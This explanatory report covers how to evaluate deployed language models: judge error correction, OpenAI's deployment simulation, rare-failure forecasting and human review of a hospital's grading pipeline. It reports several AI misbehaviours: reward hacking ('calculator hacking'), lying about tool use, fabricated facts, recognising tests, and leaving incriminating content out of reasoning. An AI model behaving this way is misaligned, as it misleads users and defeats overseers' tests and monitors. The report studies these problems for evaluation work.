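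One remedy is to use a judge from another developer, or a panel of judges from several model families, although different models can still share some errors. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of results differed between an unbalanced panel and a balanced one, but they did not show that a balanced panel agrees better with people.

### Whether a judge follows the stated policy

The hospital group's rubric is useful only if the judge applies it. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) changed the rules to test whether judges apply them. They gave 13 judges a safety policy and asked them to classify users' requests as safe or unsafe. Removing the policy barely changed the judges' accuracy, which suggests that they had learned a similar standard in training.

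The researchers then wrote two policies that departed from that standard. One classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for help with self-harm. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on a set of requests in four languages, but they changed only about 5%.

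The judges could follow unfamiliar rules that did not conflict with their training. Under an absurd policy that treated only ball sports as unsafe, most judges classified every sports-related item correctly. But Claude models and one other misclassified 15% to 45% of the requests that were dangerous by ordinary standards but allowed by the policy.

As a possible remedy, Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety from the prompt. Given the same definitions, the judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies, though still too few. The researchers warn that a judge that adapts more easily may also be easier to mislead with false information.

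Short explanations of unfamiliar terms also helped, raising the judges' average F1 score by 0.06 on requests containing recent slang or events. They did not consistently help on the requests in four languages, where the judges already knew most of the terms.

These experiments were about safety, and nobody has shown that judges are as resistant to a rubric's definition of a critical fact in an incident report. The hospital group can test this by temporarily listing the make of a pump as critical in its rubric. The judge should then start to fail summaries that leave it out.

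### Correcting the measured rate

Suppose the group improves its judge until it flags 90% of the summaries that lack a critical fact and passes 97% of the rest. The 90% sensitivity is much higher than any Fox and colleagues achieved for omissions. The judge then flags 6% of a year's summaries. That 6% includes some false flags and leaves out the omissions the judge missed, so it differs from the true rate.

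If t is the true rate, the flags come from two groups of summaries:

flagged rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

The first term is the bad summaries that the judge catches, and the second is the good ones that it wrongly flags. Solving for t gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hospital group, the formula gives (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.87, or 3.4%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges.

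The result depends heavily on the judge's error rates. If the judge had the sensitivity (24.6%) and specificity (97.3%) of Fox and colleagues' fact-checking pipeline, the same 6% flag rate would imply that 15% of summaries lacked a critical fact.

The formula can also set an alarm level. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the highest acceptable failure rate into the flagged rate to expect from an imperfect judge. If the group accepts omissions in up to 1% of summaries, it should expect this judge to flag up to 0.03 + 0.87 × 0.01, or 3.9%, of them.

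In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. They tested the correction on people's votes for one chatbot over another. It reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

The margin of error can be wide. If the hospital group had measured its judge on 200 good summaries and 100 bad ones, the corrected rate would be 3.4%, plus or minus about 2.7 percentage points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. When failures are uncommon, the group should therefore have its experts spend most of their time labelling good summaries, which are also easier to find.

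With the same number of labels, the group could skip the judge and have people read 300 random summaries. At a true rate of 3.4%, this would give a margin of about 2.1 points, slightly better than with the judge. Lee and colleagues also found that none of seven judges beat human-only evaluation on the chatbot votes, though a judge did on an easier set of questions. A judge is still useful for finding individual summaries that need fixing, and it saves labelling if the group can reuse the same error rates every month. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gets more precise estimates from few labels by limiting the judge's error rates to a plausible range, but this introduces a small bias. It tested this on synthetic and real data.

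Error rates can be reused safely only if they stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It measured GPT-5.4's errors on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, found a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97, and used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. But error rates can change with the subject. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge looking for privacy and authorisation breaches caught every one in both medical material and company emails. In one of the tests, a third of its flags on the medical material were false, compared with a tenth on the emails.

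A judge's error rates can also change with the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the bottom of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models can reverse a comparison, and in one of Fiedler's tests the result favoured the worse model with high confidence. Measuring the judge separately on each model removed much of this bias in simulations, but it requires more human labels. If the hospital group replaces the model that writes its summaries, it should measure the judge again.

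A low value also magnifies small errors. The value is 0.87 for the group's judge, so an error of one percentage point in the specificity shifts the corrected rate by about one point. For Fox and colleagues' pipeline, the value is 0.22, so the same error would shift the rate by about four points.

### When failures are rare

Suppose the group improves its summaries until only 0.1% lack a critical fact. The same judge would still flag 3.1% of them.

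| In 20,000 summaries | True rate 3.4% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lack a critical fact | 690 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 621 | 18 |
| False flags | 579 | 599 |
| Share of flags that are false | 48% | 97% |

The number of false flags hardly changes, because it depends on the number of good summaries, which is always large. For half of the flags to be correct at the lower rate, the judge would need a specificity of 99.91%. To be confident that the judge had reached that specificity, the group would have to test it on more than 3,000 good summaries and get no false flags.

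Alternatively, people can check the judge's flags. The judge would produce about 12 a week, which one investigator could read in under an hour. The investigator should also read some unflagged summaries, since checking flags doesn't reveal the omissions that the judge misses.

Larger services have too many flags for this. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges that monitor MagicSchool, an AI product for schools. In six months, the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those flags. In one case, a supplier upgraded the model behind a judge, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not got worse.

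The team chose the best judge model for each kind of failure, rewrote many rubrics so that only clear and serious cases would fail, and, for most judges, required up to five runs of the same judge to agree before raising a flag. After these changes, flags on a set of 2,482 test cases fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were real rose from 0.6% to 49%. The new judges also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had invented as a check.

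Those failures were deliberately obvious, so the test doesn't show how many subtle ones the stricter judges miss. Requiring agreement probably causes some misses. If a judge catches 90% of omissions and its errors are independent from run to run, all three runs will agree on only 73% of them. In practice, a judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so requiring agreement will lose fewer real omissions than this but also remove fewer false alarms.

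### Weighting errors by clinical consequence

So far, every missing critical fact has counted equally, but some omissions are much more dangerous than others. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to high levels of oxygen for years. Anaesthetists routinely give that much oxygen during surgery, so a risk assessment that overlooks past bleomycin treatment could lead to a patient's death.

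Clegg and colleagues built a demonstration in which one language model plays an anaesthetist and lists the risks for a patient before an operation. Others play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own lists. A judge compares the anaesthetist's list with each specialist's and gives a score out of 100. Coverage of the specialist's risks counts for 30% of the score, critical items for another 30%, correctness for 20%, and the order of priorities and the recommended actions for 10% each.

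Suppose the anaesthetist's list is perfect except that it omits one of a specialist's ten risks, bleomycin. If the judge gave 90% for both coverage and critical items, the total would be 94, which counts as "high" agreement. To prevent this, a missed major item limits the critical-items part to 40%, which lowers the total to 79. A further rule caps the whole score at 69, which counts as "low", and sends the case to a person.

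The scheme is sensible, but Clegg and colleagues give no figures on how often it catches dangerous omissions. They also point out that if both the anaesthetist model and the specialist model miss the bleomycin, the score stays high and no one is alerted. They doubt that a language model will calculate the score as instructed, and recommend giving the arithmetic to an ordinary program whose steps people can trace, though they did not test this.

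Someone also has to decide which facts are critical, and language models do this inconsistently without guidance. Fox and colleagues found that two models grading the importance of the same clinical details agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set. Two clinicians who graded separate samples never differed from the rubric-based grades by more than one level. The hospital group could write a similar rubric for its summaries, with a missing allergy at the top and a missing ward name near the bottom. A person could then check every summary that the judge flags for a fact in the top class.

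## Forecasting how often a model will fail in use

A judge with known error rates can measure how often a model fails on inputs an organisation already has. But before a release, a developer wants to know how often the model will fail on inputs users have yet to send. One way to estimate this is to have the new model reply to old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for several of the models behind ChatGPT, then checked the forecasts against real use.

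### Deployment simulation, step by step

The method is called deployment simulation. Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4.

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2. They cut each one off after a message from the user, which removes the old model's reply and everything that followed.
2. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply to that message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
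4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze a grading prompt for each kind. An LLM judge applies these prompts to the new replies, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judge grades real conversations with GPT-5.4, and the researchers compare the two rates.

If the researchers changed the grading prompts between the forecast and the check, a difference between the two rates might come from the judge rather than the model. Keeping the prompts fixed prevents this, but both rates then contain the same judge's errors. A close match therefore shows that the simulation predicted how often the judge would flag a failure, which may differ from how often the model fails if the judge is inaccurate.

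Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used GPT-5 to judge the conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, and nine involved misconduct, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing so.

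The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

### How good the forecasts were

Someone deciding whether to release a model first needs to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. OpenAI usually tests this with hard prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where both the hard prompts and the simulation applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 12 times (92%), and the hard prompts did so 7 times (54%).

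The simulation's lead over the hard prompts is smaller than it looks. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 times. The comparison also counts only large changes, and nobody can know before a release which rates will change by that much. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

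The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
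|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate its tools' actions three times as often as GPT-5.2 did. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became more common.

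Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 did not beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same, although Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that they would. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures that the judge later counted. The simulation did better than the assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), because its large errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success in forecasting lies about tools. An earlier analysis had made the simulation look better because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

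Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and a forecast of no change is hard to improve on when changes are that small. Among the other eleven, the simulation was closer than that forecast in eight. The simulation is therefore most useful for spotting large changes, which are also the ones that could affect a decision to release, but a developer has to expect some false signals.

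### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 misbehaved in a new way, using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developer intended. A user who believes the model searched the web may trust its answer too much.

The researchers knew of only one significant new kind of misconduct in these releases, and it appeared in GPT-5.1. The automated audit found it when they simulated that release afterwards, so the method could have warned OpenAI in time. This is one success with a fairly common failure, and a rarer one would be harder to find. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. Assuming it never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, this rules out new kinds of misconduct more common than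 about 3 in 100,000.

The method could find calculator hacking, but it could not predict how common it would be in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so anyone who relied on the forecast would have expected a large drop, but the rate roughly tripled.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because what users write changes. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. That run used the same model and conversations as real use, so any error in the predicted failure rate must come mainly from the simulation.

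Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-5.4 misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 replies when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, 12 times when it continues its own, and 36 times in real use. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the flawed simulation for a factor of 3. Together they make the forecast too low by a factor of 3.6. If the two errors had gone in opposite directions, they would have partly cancelled.

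Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers suspect the flaws came mainly from software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed that software.

Tools are harder to handle because an agent that edits files or sends messages can do real damage if it repeats an old task on live systems. Another language model therefore has to simulate the tools. In a test on coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, a judge tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. With a basic tool simulator, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator could also consult the original run, the code as it stood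 at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. OpenAI has since used such simulations for a release decision. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

The ChatGPT forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and all traffic through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. A hospital would probably use a business account or the API, and the published rates cover neither.

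### Evaluation awareness

Language models can often recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate how often the model fails in use.

Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise by giving complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each was a test or real use. In each group of ordinary tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Tests were often recognisable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

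The researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before its replies. In two groups of tests for misconduct, 62% and 76% of samples included reasoning about how people might be overseeing or grading the model. Such reasoning appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

Replayed conversations contain few signs of a test because the user messages are real. But in this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations. Before a release, a new model would continue conversations containing another model's replies, and the difference in style might be a sign of a test. The experiment did not check whether this happens.

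The problem of models recognising tests has grown with newer ones. According to Apollo, a testing organisation quoted by the AI news site Transformer, GPT-6 Astra recognised its tests so often that Apollo did not consider the model's low rate of misbehaviour in them substantial evidence either way.

Replaying conversations does not help if the judge misses the misbehaviour. To detect some kinds, such as stating as fact something the model has reason to think false, the judge relies on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. If a model's reasoning leaves out evidence of misconduct, the forecast and the rate that the same judge measures after release will both be too low, so they could match without being accurate.

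This gives the hospital group another reason to test its model on real incident reports, which look less like a test than invented ones.

### WildChat, a substitute for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had received free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

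Five newer OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting rates differed from the real ones by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. In a similar analysis, Williams and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Although the WildChat conversations were up to three years old, estimates based on them correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

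The forecasts were far worse for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight kinds, which include these six. A few rates close to zero may dominate the raw figure. Either way, two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, so they provide little evidence about long tasks with many tools.

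Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misconduct only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but about tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. It is unclear whether WildChat prompts can reveal a tendency to serious misconduct, or whether both rankings mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

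### Extrapolating from near misses

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. OpenAI says its experiments are practical for failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rarer failures by measuring how close a model comes to failing.

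An ordinary test records whether each reply was bad. But a model's replies are partly random, so a query that gets a safe reply in the test might get a dangerous one in one run out of a thousand. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query gets a bad reply its elicitation probability. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no bad replies even if several of the queries have an elicitation probability of 0.1%.

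With more queries, the highest elicitation probability tends to rise, and it does so in a fairly regular way. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that

−ln Q(n) = A / nᵏ

The constants A and k are estimated from the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The formula has the same form as the one Krajewski and colleagues used for benchmark scores, with the number of queries in place of compute.

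Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The formula predicts that it will fall by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | −ln Q | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
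| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.9 | 5% |

Tiny probabilities can also add up over many queries. If 500,000 queries each had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad reply would be 1 − 0.99999^(500,000), or 99.3%.

The extrapolation depends on three assumptions. First, the highest values of −ln(−ln p) must follow the Gumbel pattern. This is one of three patterns that, according to extreme value theory (the mathematics of record highs and lows), describe the highest values from many different sources. Jones and colleagues support this assumption by analogy with scaling laws and by checking it against data, but do not prove it. Second, the ten highest values in the test must be extreme enough to show the pattern. Third, future queries must resemble those in the test. This assumption fails if attackers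 learn from their attempts or users find new uses for the model.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method had an average error of a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the highest probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

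Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, which a computer can calculate directly from the token probabilities. Real harmful replies can take many forms, so the researchers had to generate many replies to each query to measure their probability. They did this in a smaller experiment, with at least 100 replies per query, and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one query would get a harmful reply more than half the time. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and all the models they tested date from 2024.

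The hospital group could look for near misses with little effort, because its model's grade is a single short label. If the supplier reveals token probabilities and the model grades without reasoning first, the group can read the chance of a wrong grade for each report from those probabilities. If a serious report gets the top grade with a probability of 60%, an ordinary test counts it as a success, but the model would miss it in four runs out of ten.

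Two newer methods can estimate the probability of rare failures from fewer samples. One of them, described in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), samples replies from a version of the model that researchers have deliberately made less safe. This version fails more often, and the method then scales each failure down to its probability in the original model. It can estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query from 500 replies, while 500 replies from the original model would usually contain no failures. But making the less safe version requires access to the model's internal workings, which most deployers lack.

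*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model fails using only its replies. A program keeps the prompts with the worst replies, generates variations on them, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth twice, and 30% of the replies in the last group count as failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The researchers tested the method on excessively long and repetitive replies. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn against reading the results, which are meant for comparing models, as failure rates in real use.

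### PredictaBoard: refusing inputs in advance

The hospital group cannot tell from a failure rate which reports its model will get wrong. If the group knew in advance, it could send those reports to a person. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a second model, called an assessor, can predict which inputs a language model will get wrong. The assessor reads each input before the language model does and estimates the chance that the language model will answer correctly.

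Two self-driving cars illustrate the benefit of predictable failures. One detects pedestrians reliably by day but often fails at night, while the other makes fewer mistakes overall, but at random. The first can be safer, because its driver knows when to take over.

An organisation can use an assessor to estimate a model's chance of success on each input, and refuse inputs where the estimate is below some threshold. Raising the threshold means refusing more inputs, but accuracy on the rest should rise. *PredictaBoard* measures the largest share of inputs the organisation can keep while holding errors below a chosen limit, such as 10%. A good result needs both an accurate model and a good assessor. If a model always fails, its failures are perfectly predictable, but the organisation would have to refuse every input.

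Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors. They trained the assessors on the models' results on one set of exam-style questions and tested them on other questions from the same set. Most assessors did about as well as guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. The best had an AUC of about 0.7.

The best pairs could keep a good share of the questions if one error in five was acceptable, partly because the best language model was already right 75% of the time. The share fell sharply when the limit was one error in ten, and was close to zero for limits stricter than one in twenty. *PredictaBoard* found that the assessors did even worse on a different set of questions.

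Even with an AUC of 0.7, the hospital group would have to check many reports for a modest gain. Suppose its model misgrades 5% of the 20,000 reports, or 1,000 a year, and a person checks the 4,000 that look riskiest. If the assessor's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for correct grades and one for errors, those 4,000 reports would include about 440 of the errors. The error rate among the other 16,000 would be 3.5% instead of 5%. Checking 4,000 reports at random would catch about 200 errors.

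These assessors were given only the text of the question. Assessors that use the language model's internal activity might do better. But any assessor has to be trained on recorded errors, and a test of 800 reports with a 5% error rate provides only 40.

### Which method suits which deployer

An organisation with logs of real inputs should replay them through the model it plans to use. The logs don't need to include replies from an earlier model, so the hospital group could use last year's incident reports even before it has deployed a model. Its model reads one report at a time and has no tools, so the group would avoid most of the difficulties OpenAI had with realism, as long as it tests with the same prompt, settings and software as in the live system.

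If the group is replacing one model with another, it should run both on the same reports and compare the results, so that a flaw in the set-up that affects both equally is not mistaken for a change. The group should favour recent reports, because Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next. If a judge does the grading, the group has to correct for the judge's errors. If 20,000 reports produce no failures of a given kind, the true rate could still be as high as 0.015%, or three a year.

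A deployer without logs can use public conversations, such as those in WildChat, if its product is an ordinary chatbot. WildChat is good enough for choosing between models with very different failure rates and for roughly estimating how common a failure will be. If the estimate is 20 failures in 100,000 replies, the deployer should plan for 60 and consider whether it could tolerate 200. For an agent that uses tools, public conversations are too different from actual use, so the deployer could instead ask the supplier for its forecasts and the failure rates it measured after earlier releases.

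A completely new use has no history to replay. Suppose the hospital group wants a chatbot that tells recently discharged patients when to come back. Nobody knows what the patients will ask, so neither replay nor extrapolation can give a failure rate. Written tests and red teaming can still find some failures.

The group could start with a small trial in which a nurse reads every reply before the patient does. If 300 conversations produce no dangerous replies, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten a month for a service that handles 1,000 conversations in that time. The group could learn more from the trial by generating each reply 100 times and looking for near misses. But patients who volunteer for a trial may be healthier and more confident than later patients, and may describe their symptoms more clearly.

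## Putting the pipeline together, reviewing it and retesting it

The hospital group has now tested the model that grades its incident reports, measured its judge's errors and replayed last year's reports. The live system connects the model and the judge to other components, such as a program that removes names from each report, and to the people who act on the grades. The system can fail even if every component passes its own test, because each component works on the previous one's output.

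### Errors that pass between components

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), call the combined effect of such interactions a cascade. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed, and a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A third-party service then classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model responds accordingly. The employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report, although each component may have worked as designed.

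Something similar could happen at the hospital group. Suppose the name-removal program passes its test because it removes nearly every name, and the grading model passes its test on reports from which staff had removed the names by hand. In live use, the program also deletes the make of a pump named after its inventor, an error that neither test could have revealed, and the model can no longer recognise a series of incidents with that pump.

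Small error rates also add up. If three independent steps are each right 95% of the time, all three are right in 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so about 2,850 of 20,000 reports would contain at least one error. If the three steps always went wrong on the same reports, 95% of reports would be free of errors. If no two steps ever went wrong on the same report, 85% would be. Overlapping errors therefore leave fewer reports with errors in a chain of steps, but they are a serious problem when one component is meant to catch another's mistakes.

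### When a judge shares the model's blind spots

Suppose the model grades 20 of the year's 400 most serious reports too low, an error rate of 5%. The group adds a judge that checks each grade and catches 80% of these errors. Four remain, which is 1% of the most serious reports.

This assumes that the judge is equally likely to catch each of the 20. If it shares the blind spots behind ten of them, it misses those ten and catches eight of the other ten. Twelve serious reports, or 3%, then remain underrated, and the judge has caught only 40% of the model's misses, even if it caught 80% of the errors in its own test.

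To find out how much the blind spots overlap, the group has to test the judge on serious reports that the group's own model has underrated. Errors planted by staff may lie outside the blind spots, so they can't replace real misses. Real misses are scarce, so the result will be imprecise. If the judge caught 16 out of 20, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way.

Warnings about shared errors are easier to find than measurements of them. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) warns that errors may be correlated when one AI system evaluates another. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), which describes tests that an LLM application must pass before release, compared the application's fixed checks with an LLM judge on 60 cases. Their verdicts agreed little better than chance (kappa of 0.13). The paper attributes this to the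 fixed checks examining structure and the judge examining content, so each can catch what the other misses. But the judge also agreed little better than chance with one of the two human evaluators (0.15, compared with 0.44 for the other), so some of the disagreement may be noise.

A different kind of check, such as the simple keyword rule that the group tried against its model, is still likely to share fewer blind spots with the model than a second language model would. The group could also have the judge grade each report before it receives the model's grade. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests a similar precaution for language models that look for security flaws in software and may rely too much on another tool's assurances.

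### Responsibilities that pass between organisations

Neumann and Singh distinguish this component cascade from a stakeholder cascade, in which different organisations control different components and each can usually see and change only its own. In the pump example, the model's supplier would find the model unchanged, and the contractor that runs the name-removal program would find the program removing names as agreed. Both could reasonably conclude that the fault was somebody else's.

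Neumann and Singh argue that current audits leave this gap open. Tests of a model leave out the components around it, and tests of the finished application can reveal a wrong result without showing what caused it. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often cascades cause harm.

They recommend tracing data through the whole system. The hospital group can do this by feeding unprocessed reports into the live pipeline and saving what each component passes on. Comparing a nurse's original report with the text the model received would show within minutes that the pump had been left out. The group should also make one person responsible for the whole pipeline and require its suppliers to announce changes in advance.

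### Which reports a person should read

The group has to decide which of the model's grades people should check. The table compares four choices. It assumes that the model underrates 20 serious reports a year and wrongly gives the top grade to 196 others, that a second model grades 1,000 reports differently, and that each check takes three minutes.

| Reports a person reads | Number a year | Hours a year | Underrated serious reports among them (of 20) |
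|---|---|---|---|
| Every report | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Those with the top grade | 576 | 29 | 0 |
| Those on which two models disagree | 1,000 | 50 | 8 to 16 |
| A random 2% | 400 | 20 | 0.4 on average |

Reading only the top-graded reports removes false alarms but misses every serious report with a lower grade. Also reading those with the second-highest grade would help if most underrated reports are there. Reading the reports on which the two models disagree is the most efficient way to find underrated ones, but it cannot reveal errors that both models make. The figure of 8 is based on the assumption that the second model also underrates half of the serious reports that the first one underrates.

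The random sample is still worth reading, because it shows how common ordinary errors are among the reports that nobody would otherwise check. The group could read the top-graded reports, the disagreements and a random 2% of the rest in about 100 hours a year.

### How well people check a machine's work

A reviewer who reads a report that the model has graded too low may still accept the grade because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. According to Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

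In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers prepared all the figures by hand but labelled them on screen as an AI's suggestions. Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the task's rules to spot. A grade that is too low is probably as hard to notice, because the reviewer has to apply the severity scale to see that it is wrong. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many of the participants' mistakes the suggestions caused.

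Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a figure. They let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy did not fall (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors. The hospital group could require a one-line reason for accepting a grade as well as for changing it, so that accepting is not easier.

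Expertise does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions one group received, and NEJM Clinician reports that this group scored significantly lower.

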